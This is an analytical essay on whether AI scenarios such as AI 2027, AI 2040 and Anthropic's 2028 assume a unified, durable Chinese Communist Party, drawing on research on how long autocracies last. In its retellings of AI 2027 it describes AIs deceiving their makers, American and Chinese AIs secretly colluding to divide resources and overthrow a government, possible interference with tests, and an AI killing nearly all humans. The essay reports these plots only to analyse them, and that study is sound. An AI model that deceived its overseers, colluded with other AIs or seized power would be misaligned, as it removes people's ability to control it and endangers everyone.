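# Assumptions about Chinese Communist Party stability in AI scenarios

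## The Chinese party-state and the two assumptions made about it

An AI scenario is a story about how advanced artificial intelligence might develop over some years and how companies and governments would respond. Planners often write several contrasting scenarios to test plans rather than to predict one outcome. A safety policy that works in four out of five imagined futures is a better choice than one that works only in the future its designers expected. China's government appears in nearly all of these scenarios. It usually acts as a single decision-maker, and it is usually still in power at the end, little changed.

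That habit contains two assumptions. The unity assumption is that China acts as one decision-maker with one set of aims. The durability assumption is that Communist Party rule lasts through the period the scenario covers. Both may be reasonable, but they can fail separately, for different reasons and with different results.

### Why China is in the story

Scenario writing appeals to people in AI policy partly because forecasting has worked poorly for them. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy, notes that AI experts disagree widely about risks and timing, and that experts and experienced forecasters still disagreed widely with each other after a long forecasting tournament. The group instead proposes choosing a few "strategic parameters", features of the world that determine which strategies make sense, and examining how well a plan works as their values change.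 Typical parameters include when powerful AI arrives and how hard it is to make safe.

Scenarios include China through parameters of this kind. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built its set *Advanced AI Possible Futures* on nine of them. They include whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, whether Washington and Beijing have both launched huge projects to outpace each other, and whether at least 20 countries and regions, including China, have agreed on binding limits to AI development. The think tank also considered a Chinese move against Taiwan that cuts off the supply of AI chips, but left it out of the final nine. All of these presuppose a government in Beijing that can fund projects, sign agreements or attack Taiwan. The think tank also considered and rejected the 2024 US presidential election as a parameter,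 but no parameter on its published lists concerns who governs China, or how firmly.

### How the party-state works

The Communist Party has ruled China since 1949. The term "party-state" covers the party together with the government, army and courts it directs. The party had 101.3 million members at the end of 2025, according to its own statistical bulletin, *中国共产党党内统计公报* (China Today, 2026).

Formally, the party's authority comes from its members. Every five years, more than 2,000 delegates meet at a party congress to approve a new Central Committee, which then elects the Politburo, the Politburo Standing Committee and the general secretary. In practice, the choices come from the top. Asia Society's *Understanding the Black Box of Chinese Politics* explains that leaders and their rivals bargain over the posts in private, and the congress ratifies the result.

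The Central Committee of 2022 began with 205 full members and 171 alternates, according to IANS's *Empty seats at China's plenum hint at how Xi will remake elite* (2026). It meets at least once a year in sessions called plenums. Its Politburo had 23 members in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026), seven of whom formed the Standing Committee, the country's top decision-making body. Xi Jinping has been general secretary since 2012. The next party congress is due in the second half of 2027. Observers widely expect Xi to take a fourth term there, and he has not named a successor.

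Xi also chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, the paramilitary police and the militia. These forces formally serve the party, not the country. Purges have left only one member besides Xi on the commission, as ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) reported in October.

The government carries out the party's decisions. Its cabinet, the State Council, works under a premier who is also the party's second-ranking official. The legislature has nearly 3,000 delegates, all chosen from candidate lists that the party draws up. A party commission oversees the courts, the prosecutors, the police and the intelligence ministry.

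The party exercises authority over these institutions through several mechanisms, which Lawrence (2021) describes in *China's Political System in Charts*. A province's party secretary outranks its governor, who also serves as a deputy secretary of the provincial party committee. Inside each ministry, a "leading Party members group" decides major matters, controls appointments, and answers to the party committee that created it. Discipline inspectors, who investigate party members for corruption and disloyalty, post teams to state offices and sit in on their meetings. Some ministries also report to party departments, as the culture ministry does to the propaganda department. Few senior officials are outside the party. As of early 2025, only one minister was not a member, according to Carbon Brief's *China's political hierarchy*.

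The party is present in business too. According to China Today, 1.69 million of the party's 5.43 million basic units nationwide are inside enterprises. These figures do not measure how often a company's party branch overrules its managers.

### Unity and durability

The party's rules describe an organisation that acts as one. In China Daily's (2023) English text of the party constitution, Article 3 obliges members to "firmly oppose all factional and clique activities". Article 10 subordinates the minority to the majority, lower bodies to higher ones, and everyone to the party congress and the Central Committee. Under Article 16, only the Central Committee may decide major national policies. A province or ministry that thinks a decision unsuitable may ask for a change, but if the request is refused, it must carry out the decision and keep its disagreement private.

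The system is looser in practice. Asia Society, writing around the time of the 2022 congress, described politics in Beijing as a contest among informal networks that form around powerful patrons. Outsiders have to guess who belongs to each network from shared birthplaces, schools and past jobs. Provinces also get some room to adapt and experiment with policy, though Asia Society warns against making too much of this, since Xi has steadily centralised power. *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025) found that regional and local governments also have some autonomy in designing AI measures.

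None of this refutes the unity assumption, since every large state delegates and a scenario writer can ignore details such as a provincial subsidy scheme. The assumption fails in a way that matters when part of the party-state does something important that the leadership did not choose and cannot stop.

China's leaders do not take the party's durability for granted. The Central Committee's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (Xinhua, 2026), issued after its October 2026 plenum, credits the party with two ways to escape "the historical cycle of rise and fall": popular oversight of government and the party's reform of itself. In 2018 the party wrote its leadership more firmly into the state constitution. According to Lawrence, an article in the party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, defended the change by blaming the Soviet collapse on Moscow's decision in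 1990 to drop the equivalent clause. Such statements are evidence that China's leaders are worried, but poor evidence that the party is weak, since leaders who fear losing power may guard it better.

Either assumption can fail while the other holds. In 1967, during Mao Zedong's Cultural Revolution, rival Red Guard factions fought in Chinese cities, rebels overthrew provincial party leaderships, and Mao sent in the army to restore order. Communist rule survived even though China had nothing like a single chain of command. In Iran, the last shah made the basic decisions on domestic politics, foreign policy and oil with a few advisers he chose himself, so a foreign government could fairly have treated the country as one decision-maker. Mass protests still ended his regime in 1979.

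### A ladder of political change

"Instability" in China can mean anything from a dropped policy to a revolution. The ladder below orders the possibilities by how much changes.

| Rung | What happens | Assumption that fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy reversal | The same leaders abandon a major policy | Neither | China drops its zero-Covid controls, 2022 |
| Leader exit | The top leader loses office by death, illness, retirement or removal | Neither, if a successor takes over quickly | Egypt after the killing of President Sadat, 1981 |
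| Contested succession | Rivals dispute who rules, for months or longer | Unity | The Soviet Union after Stalin's death, 1953 |
| Loss of central control | Provinces, ministries or army units stop obeying the centre | Unity | China, 1967 |
| Regime breakdown | Communist Party rule ends, whatever replaces it | Durability | The equivalent in Iran, 1979 |
| Democratisation | Leaders who win competitive elections take over | Durability | Tunisia after 2011 |

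A country need not pass through the rungs one by one. A leader can die and leave an orderly succession, and a regime can fall within weeks of seeming secure. A breakdown can also end the country's unity. If the party fell in a civil war, both assumptions would fail together.

Much of the confusion comes from mixing up leader exit, regime breakdown and democratisation. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) distinguishes the three in a data set of 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, in countries of more than a million people. It defines a regime by the basic rules, written and unwritten, that determine which groups supply the leadership and whether those groups can restrain the leader. By that definition, Egypt's regime survived Sadat's death, because Hosni Mubarak, another officer from his inner circle, took over under the same rules. Iran's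 regime ended with the fall of the shah, even though another autocracy immediately replaced it.

About 45 percent of leadership changes in these autocracies brought a change of regime, and more than half of those regime changes led to a new autocracy, so fewer than 23 percent of leadership changes led to democracy. These figures are averages over military juntas, monarchies, personal dictatorships and one-party states, not odds for China. They do show that using leadership change, regime change or democratisation as a stand-in for another can be very misleading. Geddes and colleagues calculate that counting every change of leader as a change of regime understates the stability of autocracies by about 50 percent, while counting only democratisations overstates how long autocratic regimes survive by 100 percent.

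The end of Communist Party rule would therefore not necessarily bring democracy. A military government, a nationalist strongman or a successor party with many of the same officials could take over. Democratisation has become a more common outcome since the Cold War ended, but Geddes and colleagues also report preliminary evidence that it is less likely where the fallen dictator had wide personal discretion over policy, or where force or violence ended the regime. Asia Society describes Xi's system as, in effect, one-man rule, which by that finding would make democratisation less likely in China. The comparison is loose, however, because Geddes and colleagues' examples are Qaddafi in Libya and Saleh in Yemen, and neither had an organisation comparable to the Chinese party beneath him.

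### Reasons to fix a factor, and reasons to vary it

Scenario writers may have good reasons to hold Chinese politics constant, the most practical of which is simplicity. According to Convergence Analysis, reasoning through every combination of parameters is feasible only up to about four to six parameters. One study it reviews had five parameters and 486 combinations, and another had 14 parameters and more than 15 million combinations. The Centre for Future Generations used nine yes-or-no parameters, which make 512 combinations, and then merged and discarded combinations until about ten scenarios remained. A tenth parameter with seven values, one for each rung of the ladder and one for no change, would have raised the starting number to 3,584. Writers have to hold some things constant so that readers can follow the rest. The scenario planner Pierre Wack called these "predetermined elements",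 and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Assess What Is Certain in a Sea of Unknowns* defends them as a way to keep the exercise from becoming limitless.

Another reason is that even a regime with real weaknesses will probably survive the few years that many AI scenarios cover. The relevant measure is the annual hazard, the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the annual hazard were 1 percent, a number used only for illustration, the chance of the event would be about 5 percent over five years and about 63 percent over a century.

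A factor may also be irrelevant to the decision at hand. A company choosing how to protect its models from theft this year would probably choose the same safeguards whoever led China. The Centre for Future Generations applied a similar test when it left out futures in which powerful models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It considered these futures less useful to policymakers, though not unlikely.

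The general case against treating a factor as fixed starts from the fact that planners often do it unknowingly. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar 2002) describes a method for finding these assumptions. The planner first lists what a plan takes for granted, then picks out the assumptions that are both "load-bearing", meaning that the plan fails if they do, and vulnerable, meaning that events could plausibly overturn them. For each of these, the planner writes a scenario in which the assumption fails, then looks for warning signs to watch and precautions to take. Most assumptions, such as Dewar's example that the sun will rise tomorrow, do not need this treatment.

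Two of his cases show that an assumption can deserve attention whether or not it turns out to be wrong. Late in 2000, his team told a manufacturing company's head of planning that the company's plans seemed to depend on an endless boom. He was taken aback, and the market turned before the company had fully considered a downturn. In 1987, the team found that a proposed US military doctrine rested on an unstated assumption that the American lead in long-range weapons would last. The assumption turned out to be sound, but the team's finding led the military to add the need to keep that lead to the doctrine.

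Even an unlikely event can dominate a decision if its consequences are large enough. Factors also interact, and Convergence Analysis points out that a planner who studies them one at a time will miss effects that appear only in combination. For example, a leader's death in Beijing might change little in a quiet year but a great deal in the month when an AI treaty is up for signature.

Wack's idea of a predetermined element applies only to developments that will probably happen however the other uncertainties turn out. If a scenario has AI take the jobs of tens of millions of people within three years while Chinese politics stays the same, its author is assuming that the job losses would not affect the party, which needs to be argued for separately.

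A set of scenarios can vary the factor without covering the whole ladder. It can hold durability constant and vary only whether Beijing acts as one, or hold unity constant and vary only whether the party is still in power. Either option adds one yes-or-no parameter, which would double the Centre's 512 combinations to 1,024 before any sifting.

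## How published AI scenarios portray the Chinese government

Readers can judge how far each published scenario holds the party-state constant by checking whether China acts as one decision-maker, whether its top leader changes, whether there is unrest, whether Chinese companies resist the government, and whether the party still rules at the end.

Three texts follow the contest between the United States and China closely enough to show how they portray the Chinese government. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month forecast, with two alternative endings, of the race to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Its sequel, *AI 2040* (AI Futures Project, July 2026), proposes "Plan A", an agreement between Washington and Beijing that delays superintelligence until 2040, and presents it as a recommendation,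 not a prediction. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of both, gives his own account of the sequel in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The third text, *2028* (2026), by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, sketches one future in which American AI leads China's by one to two years and another in which China has nearly caught up.

| Storyline | Is China one actor? | Does the top leader change? | Is there unrest? | Do firms resist the state? | Does party rule survive? |
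|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Yes | No | No | Barely: some hold back chips in 2026 | Until AI kills almost everyone in 2030 |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Yes, until about 2030 | Only when the regime falls | Mass protests around 2030 | Barely, as above | No: a coup and elections around 2030 |
| *AI 2040*, Plan A | Yes | None in Alexander's account | None in Alexander's account | None in Alexander's account | Apparently: a "paramount leader" still governs after 2040 |
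| Anthropic, large American lead | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Anthropic, near parity | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

In all five storylines, China acts as a single, unified actor for as long as humans are in charge. No Chinese leader dies in office, retires or loses a power struggle. Party rule ends in two of the five, both times because of what AI systems do. Where a storyline doesn't address a question, the table records no change, since most readers would assume that nothing changed.

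The sample is small, and three of its five storylines come from one team, so it cannot show what most AI scenarios assume. It does include one unusually widely read scenario, *AI 2027*. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the notes to a 2026 podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, reports that millions of people have read the scenario, including US Vice President Vance.

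### One decision-maker, with hawks and doves

Kokotajlo and colleagues invent a leading American developer, OpenBrain, and a leading Chinese one, DeepCent, to avoid singling out real firms. In their story, DeepCent is about six months behind in mid-2026, and China has about 12 percent of the world's computing power for AI, much of it on older chips. The General Secretary prefers factories to software and distrusts software companies. Hawks in the party warn him that he can no longer ignore the AI race, and he commits to it fully.

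He then nationalises Chinese AI research in stages. At first the companies share only ideas. By the end of the year they share trained models and split tasks between their data centres, and the best researchers end up in a single collective under DeepCent. The state builds a closed zone for the project at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a giant data centre, offices and housing. More than 80 percent of China's new AI chips go there, and the share rises to over 90 percent by the end of 2026.

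In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario AI 2027, Chinese companies put up very little resistance to consolidation. A footnote cites firms that "don't want to contribute 100% of their compute to the national AI effort" as a reason the effort's share of computing power is not higher. Those firms keep some chips for other work for a few months, and the scenario does not mention their reluctance again. By August 2027, DeepCent has the use of nearly all of China's AI computing power. When the party later orders DeepCent to adopt a particular method of making its AI safe, it complies. Real Chinese firms had not merged on this schedule. In May 2026, Anthropic was still writing about Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot as separate businesses.

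The party in this story has factions. In August 2027 the doves suggest trying harder to steal OpenBrain's newest model, perhaps by getting agents inside a data centre, while the hawks want action against Taiwan, which makes most of America's AI chips. Both camps want to catch up and differ only over how. Neither leaks, stalls, acts without permission or tries to replace the General Secretary, so the unity assumption holds throughout by the standard set out earlier.

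American politics is much messier in the same story, with disputes and leaks that have no equivalent in Beijing before 2030. The President decides not to nationalise OpenBrain after his advisers warn against it. A whistleblower gives the *New York Times* a memo about an AI that is deceiving its makers. Congress issues subpoenas. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs off when employees protest. The two endings diverge at a committee vote on whether to keep using the suspect AI. The committee votes six to four to keep using it in one ending and six to four to slow down in the other.

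Some of that difference is justified, because Chinese leaders settle their arguments in private and an American writer who described a split in the Politburo would be guessing. But a reader cannot tell whether Kokotajlo and colleagues considered a split and thought it unlikely, or left it out for lack of information.

The plot of *AI 2027* depends on Chinese unity. In August 2027, China has 10 percent of the world's AI computing power, compared with 20 percent for OpenBrain and 70 percent for all American companies. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe centralisation as China's only advantage. Pooling nearly all of China's chips gives DeepCent about half of OpenBrain's computing power, and with the help of a stolen American model it is two months behind. If Chinese companies had kept half of their chips, DeepCent would have about a quarter of OpenBrain's computing power and would presumably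 be further behind.

That two-month gap is the main argument OpenBrain's leaders have against pausing when the evidence of deception appears. A slower or more quarrelsome merger in China would therefore weaken the American case for racing, and the decision whether to race determines how the story ends. In assumption-based planning terms, the assumption of Chinese unity is load-bearing.

Anthropic's wording treats the Communist Party and Chinese AI labs as united. It refers to labs "under the jurisdiction and control" of the party, and the title of its second scenario refers to an AI ecosystem that the party controls. Some of its own evidence suggests less unity. Executives at leading Chinese labs publicly complain that they are short of computing power and blame American export controls, and one at a large cloud company called the effect of supplying restricted chips to China "huge, really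 huge". Anthropic says the people in China who call the controls futile are mostly officials and state media, and it suspects them of trying to influence American policy. So the companies and the government are at least telling foreigners different things about a central question of AI policy. Anthropic doesn't explore this difference in either of its scenarios for 2028.

*AI 2040* also considers a Chinese government that cheats as a unified actor. In the scenario, the United States and China place nearly all their AI chips in data centres that the other side can inspect, and the plan has to be safe even if China hides some. Alexander describes a worst case in which Beijing conceals 1.5 percent of its chips and trains a dangerous military AI on them. *AI 2040* calculates that this would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage, and a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's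 site quotes it as putting a covert project's chance of victory below 10 percent. A ministry, army unit or company that hid chips without the leadership's knowledge would be a different problem. Inspectors might catch the hidden chips in either case, but the right response would probably differ.

### How party rule ends in *AI 2027*

In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using the deceptive AI, which designs a more powerful successor to be loyal to it. By November 2027 DeepCent is three months behind. The General Secretary realises that advanced AI could let the United States "easily cause regime change in China". Chinese safety researchers have also frightened him with evidence that the AIs may not be under human control. He offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause development. The American President refuses because he believes he is winning.

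Fear for the party's survival drives the plot only once before the collapse of 2030, and Kokotajlo and colleagues have it push China towards compromise. The same fear could as easily make China refuse to compromise, because a leader who fears that foreigners will overthrow him has a good reason to keep their inspectors out of his data centres.

In 2028 the American and Chinese AIs, neither of which shares its owners' aims, reach an understanding. The next year they persuade both governments to accept a peace agreement under which a jointly designed AI replaces both AIs. The new AI serves the two it replaced, and in mid-2030 it releases biological weapons that kill nearly everyone. The Communist Party ends along with the population it governed. Strictly speaking, this contradicts the assumption that the Party will endure, but the cause of its end has nothing to do with China.

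The Chinese government actually collapses in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. OpenBrain shuts down its deceptive AI, starts again with more transparent models and eventually builds Safer-4, a superintelligence that obeys an American committee of executives and officials. China's leaders suspect that DeepCent's AI may be deceiving them, but they cannot slow down without losing ground, so they resort to wishful thinking and order the company to use a safety method that only looks promising.

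By June 2028 the Chinese government has built the resulting system, DeepCent-2, into its armed forces and takes its advice. American diplomats warn that it is probably disloyal and offer to prove it if they can examine the model. The Chinese suspect a trick and decline, but agree to run a set of American-designed tests on their own machines, using older models. DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans point out that DeepCent-2 may have been running security at those data centres, and the talks make no further progress.

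The following month, DeepCent-2 secretly offers Safer-4 a deal. DeepCent-2 doesn't care about China and wants resources for itself. The two systems agree to divide outer space, with the stronger American side getting most of the property. DeepCent-2 will also let Safer-4 replace the Chinese government with an American puppet state in return for a few percent more of the property. Meanwhile, the governments sign a public treaty, and both sides begin replacing their AI chips with new ones that can run only systems bound by it. The device that enforces the public treaty also secretly enforces the private deal.

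In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al.), "surprisingly widespread" pro-democracy protests break out in China around 2030, and the party's own AI systems sabotage its efforts to suppress them. The protests grow into a bloodless, drone-assisted coup, followed by democratic elections. The American and Chinese superintelligences had been planning this for years. Similar events take place in other countries, leading to a federal world government that carries the United Nations name but is obviously controlled by the United States. The General Secretary fears such an outcome in the scenario's other ending, the race ending.

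The scenario describes these events in a few sentences, which leave out what the protesters are angry about, who leads the coup, which side the army takes and who stands in the elections. No slump, purge or succession struggle comes first. Democratisation follows regime breakdown almost at once, although more than half of the regime changes in the historical data of Geddes and colleagues led to another autocracy. That record is a weak objection to the scenario, because it contains nothing like a revolution planned by two superintelligences. Because the revolution depends on their planning, the episode is also not evidence that Kokotajlo and colleagues expect Chinese politics to produce one without such help.

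Chinese leaders who are secure in office make every Chinese decision that shapes the story, all before 2030. They merge the labs, steal the American model, refuse to let Americans examine DeepCent-2, and agree to the treaty. By the time the party falls, the new chips already enforce the treaty, so the collapse cannot upset it. The scenario therefore doesn't show what would happen if Beijing were in turmoil while the race or the negotiations were still open.

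The ending's one serious political idea is that a government can lose power by handing the work of its police and soldiers to systems it cannot check. The story gives no evidence on whether real AI systems are making party rule stronger or more brittle. Kokotajlo and colleagues also wrote the race ending first, then added this ending to show "a more hopeful way things could end". They label the whole scenario a forecast, but a democratic China suits a hopeful ending so well that the last page deserves less weight as a forecast than the chapters on chips and algorithms.

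### The same leadership until 2040

Assuming that China's leadership stays the same is a much bigger simplification over fourteen years than over two. Anthropic's scenarios, from May 2026, end in 2028. The only party congress in that period is in 2027, and observers widely expect Xi Jinping to stay on. *AI 2040* runs past the congresses due in 2032 and 2037, and Xi will turn 87 in its final year. Alexander refers only to "the paramount leader of China", so a handover could have happened without being mentioned. If so, it went smoothly enough to leave the agreement intact.

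*AI 2040 Plan A* deliberately treats the American and Chinese governments very differently. According to Alexander, it stipulates that the United States makes only good choices, while everyone else has to behave believably and will try to thwart America when that benefits them. Much of the work on the plan went into explaining why Beijing would agree to it. The explanation is that Chinese leaders also fear that AI is moving too fast and that they are losing, so an enforced tie would suit them. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, an unofficial digest, quotes the scenario as describing China as an actor in whom power "would not concentrate by default". In the scenario, the United States leads in both AI and computing power in 2029, and its lead would compound.

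This explains why a Chinese government would sign in about 2029 better than it explains why a later one would stay. The motive depends on China being behind, and the plan lets other countries catch up, which 80,000 Hours lists as one of the plan's four founding principles. If Chinese companies had drawn level by 2036, China's leader would have less to gain from a tie than the leader who signed.

The deal in the scenario could fail. The digest quotes the scenario's warning that "treaties can't last forever", with the example of the START nuclear treaties, which fell apart after thirty years. Alexander adds the nuclear agreement with Iran, which by his count barely lasted two. The two governments therefore use the pause to make progress on safety, because merely waiting would probably leave the problem unsolved. The newest American data centres are in Mongolia and the newest Chinese ones are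 in Canada, so each side can easily force the destruction of the other's if the deal breaks down.

According to 80,000 Hours' notes, the authors give Plan A "or something like it" a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. The critic Dave Friedman reports a range of 3 to 15 percent among individual authors; the looser wording of the first figure may explain the difference. He also reports that their analysis gives the agreement roughly a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, or a little over 6 percent a year if the risk is spread evenly. Neither account breaks this risk down by cause, so it is unclear how much of it, if any, the authors attribute to a change of leadership in Beijing.

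The plan also assumes that Chinese politics can remain stable through an economic upheaval. In 80,000 Hours' summary, only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs by 2036 or 2037, and the economy could double in size every year. A "citizens' dividend" keeps people comfortable, but Kokotajlo still expects enormous social effects. He says in the interview that political factions "would be totally destroyed and rebuilt", and he compares the change to the way the Industrial Revolution altered religion and ideology as well as wealth. If he is right, a Chinese political system that looks much the same in 2040 would be surprising and would need an explanation. One might be that a rich state can buy off discontent, but Alexander's account describes the American dividend and mentions no Chinese equivalent.

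That account mentions a coup once, as something for AI to contain. Around 2040, the two countries give AI systems they have come to trust ultimate control of matters such as nuclear weapons. Human leaders still make day-to-day policy, but if someone seizes power and tries to launch the missiles, the AI refuses. The account therefore considers political violence only at the end of the plan, when a trustworthy AI can limit the damage, and not in a year such as 2033, when that safeguard would not yet exist.

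Anthropic comes closest to identifying political stability as the missing variable. It lists four fronts on which the United States and China compete: the most capable models, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and "resilience", meaning a country's ability to stay politically stable through the economic transition. It calls resilience a critical advantage for countries that have it and a vulnerability for those that don't, but says its essay will not focus on it. The essay's two futures diverge because of American policy, chiefly on chip exports and on Chinese labs' use of American models' outputs to train their own.

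Leaving out the possibility of political instability in China is defensible in an essay about export controls, because the horizon is short and Congress can change chip rules but has little say over politics in Beijing. Anthropic also competes with Chinese labs and favours stricter controls, which are easiest to justify against a stable, capable opponent. The omission matters more in the first scenario, where a large American lead gives Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade. That leverage is useful only if the Chinese government can keep its promises, and it might not be able to make a deal at all if the economic transition shook China badly enough.

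The Centre for Future Generations arranges its five scenarios, each with two possible endings, by whether AI that automates research brings rapid progress or progress levels off, and by whether one dominant actor controls advanced AI or several compete. Neither criterion covers Chinese political stability, and the Centre's nine parameters leave out who governs China. Stability still bears on the second criterion, because a breakdown in Beijing could divide a national AI programme among several owners.

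### Objections to the portrayal

The fullest criticism of the politics in *AI 2040* is Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He argues that *AI 2040* mistakes a shared fear for a bargain that both sides would keep. The United States and China might both dread uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who leads, who inspects military sites and who gets the gains. The concessions that would attract Beijing, such as access to American research and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is least likely to accept. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment.

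Friedman also objects to what he calls an "awakening" theory of politics. He takes the scenario's FAQ to mean that the Communist Party has not yet grasped what superintelligence would mean and will change its position once it does. Friedman thinks Chinese leaders could fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI of their own to a stronger international project that exposed their research and loosened the party's control. In his view, the party sees technological self-reliance as essential to the regime's security.

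Third, Friedman concludes that Plan A gives each country the strengths of both. China can finance infrastructure, direct companies and allocate land and power, but it is much less suited to independent audits, honest disclosure about military projects or believable limits on the party's discretion. Plan A requires China to provide those audits, disclosures and limits, and requires America to command its industry as China does.

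Friedman's objections are strong against the claim that Beijing would agree, but they mostly don't address the assumption that the Chinese government is unified. When he describes American politics, he names Congress, the courts, federal agencies, the states and the companies. When he describes Chinese politics, he writes about what "the Party" wants. He gives China different preferences from those in the scenario but, like the scenario, treats it as a single actor. He comes closer to the question of durability when he notes that verification cannot give either state a reason to keep to the agreement as leadership changes. He instead proposes a series of narrow, reversible commitments, with withdrawal periods and domestic laws that can survive a change of leader.

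A reader who commented on AI Futures Project's announcement admired the scenario's detail but wanted its political assumptions stated explicitly, even if only as a list. The reader focused mainly on the US government and asked why, if alarmed, it would not simply take over the AI companies. A similar list of assumptions about the Chinese government would also be easy to add.

Plan A describes itself as the least bad plan its authors know of, and a plan can be worth having even if it will probably not happen. That partly justifies stipulating that America acts wisely, since an American reader can try to make it true. It is a weaker defence of the plan's assumptions about China, whose behaviour is supposed to be realistic. In comments on the discussion site LessWrong, AI Futures Project's Kokotajlo took seriously a rival plan for a longer halt and was open to tighter limits on sharing research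 if the political will appeared. The exchange was about secrecy and speed, and both sides treated "Washington" and "Beijing" as single actors.

Kokotajlo has changed one part of his proposal. According to 80,000 Hours, he said in the July 2026 interview that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects a slowdown in America to slow China too, because Chinese progress draws heavily on American progress. This version requires less from the Chinese government at the start, so it depends less on who is in charge there.

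### What Chinese-language coverage left out

Chinese readers could have checked these portrayals, but few encountered the political part of the story. The *AI 2027* website was accessible in China without special software in April 2025, despite its account of the party's fall. Chinese-language coverage in the first days after publication left out the democratic revolution. Sina Finance, a large financial site, and *The Paper*, a news outlet, ran the same article, with a timeline that omitted every reference to China. One video on the platform Bilibili accurately retold most of the early Chinese plot but skipped the protests of 2030. A blogger described the theft of the American model and the Chinese AI's betrayal but left out the slowdown ending.

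Outsiders cannot tell who made these cuts. Writers may have censored themselves to protect their accounts, or editors may have intervened, but there is no sign of an official order. Some of the omissions may not be political, since AI Futures Project's own English summary of the slowdown ending mentions the bargain with China's AI but leaves out the protests, the coup and the elections. Brevity could explain why the revolution is missing, but it does not explain why a timeline leaves out China entirely.

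The liveliest Chinese discussion was on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where a thread on the scenario received more than 150,000 views. Many contributors complained that it portrayed China as the villain, and some dismissed it as close to science fiction. One argued that geopolitical instability and human factors could disrupt the whole timeline.

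## How long one-party regimes last and how well their collapse has been forecast

The simplest way to test the assumption that the Chinese Communist Party will stay in power is to look at how long other autocracies have lasted. One-party regimes occasionally end, and the expected rate for China depends on which past regimes it most resembles.

### How party, military and personal dictatorships end

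Political scientists commonly sort dictatorships by who holds power, a scheme that goes back to *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* (Geddes, 1999). In a party regime, a ruling party controls policy, appointments and the security forces, and can sometimes restrain the leader. In a military regime, the officer corps has that role. In a personalist regime, one leader controls policy and appointments, and neither a party nor the army can restrain him.

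Geddes and colleagues applied the scheme to their 280 regimes, adding monarchies and a few rarer types. The median regime lasted 14 years. Military and personalist regimes lasted a median of eight years, and about 13 percent of military regimes fell in a typical year, compared with about 2 percent of monarchies. Party regimes were also long-lived. Their lifespans resembled those of unbroken periods of autocracy, which can include several successive regimes and last a median of 23 years in one widely used data set.

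Coups, uprisings, insurgencies or invasions ended more than 60 percent of the party regimes that broke down and more than 80 percent of the personalist ones, while military rulers more often negotiated their exit. Personalist leaders have more reason to cling to power, since 69 percent of them suffered exile, prison or death after losing office, compared with 37 percent of party leaders.

Fewer than one in five forced breakdowns led to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of unforced ones. Geddes and colleagues warn that these are raw comparisons, and that the conditions that make a transition violent may also make democracy unlikely. Based on the record since 1990, they would expect about two in three party-regime breakdowns and about half of personalist ones to lead to democracy, before allowing for the effects of violence.

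Breakdowns also come in clusters. There were 16 communist countries in 1988. Within a few years, five of them, including the Soviet Union and East Germany, had ceased to exist. Another five had become democracies, and Afghanistan had fallen to warlords. The old regime survived in the other five, including China. An analyst who used the previous four decades to estimate communist regimes' annual risk of breakdown in 1987 would have arrived at a very low number and been badly wrong about the next four years.

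### Regimes born in revolution

China's regime also belongs to a smaller and more durable group, those that came out of a social revolution. *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, 2020) uses data going back to 1900 to test whether such regimes last longer. It counts a revolution as social when a mass movement from outside the state violently overthrows the old rulers, the old state collapses, and the new rulers set about remaking society by force. Only 20 regimes since 1900 qualify, including those of China, the Soviet Union, Mexico, Vietnam, Cuba and Iran.

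Revolutionary autocracies have lasted nearly 40 years on average and other autocracies 15, according to a study summarized in Inkstick's *Revolutions and Lasting Change, Part II*. About 71 percent of the revolutionary regimes survived for 30 years or more, compared with 19 percent of the others.

Lachapelle and colleagues measured the effect of revolutionary origins with a Cox regression, a statistical model that estimates how much a trait multiplies the yearly risk of breakdown. After they controlled for income, growth, population and oil wealth, revolutionary regimes had a risk about 74 percent lower than others. When they also controlled for regime type, the gap narrowed to about 61 percent, because revolutionary regimes usually have ruling parties and party regimes last longer anyway. The second figure may understate the effect, because a revolution often produces a strong ruling party,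 and controlling for the party removes that part of the revolution's effect.

Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, who co-wrote the study, attribute the durability of revolutionary regimes to war. Revolutionaries attack powerful interests at home and abroad, which usually leads to war. The war may destroy the new regime, but a regime that survives emerges with a united leadership, an army that the party built and commands, and no rival organisations strong enough to lead an opposition. China's communists did most of their fighting before they took power in 1949, but the result was much the same.

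This is probably the best evidence for the durability assumption, but it has several weaknesses. Twenty cases is a very small sample, and much of the result depends on a handful of long-lived regimes. When Lachapelle and colleagues controlled for regime type and dropped the four longest-lived cases (Mexico, the Soviet Union, China and Vietnam), the remaining effect was no longer statistically significant. Without the controls for regime type, the effect remained significant even after they dropped six cases.

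Using the finding to predict China's survival is also somewhat circular, since China's survival so far is part of the evidence for it. The main data set leaves out the two shortest-lived revolutionary governments, Finland's in 1918 and Hungary's in 1919, because neither lasted into a new calendar year. The estimated reduction in risk is about 48 percent in a version of the analysis that includes them and controls for regime type.

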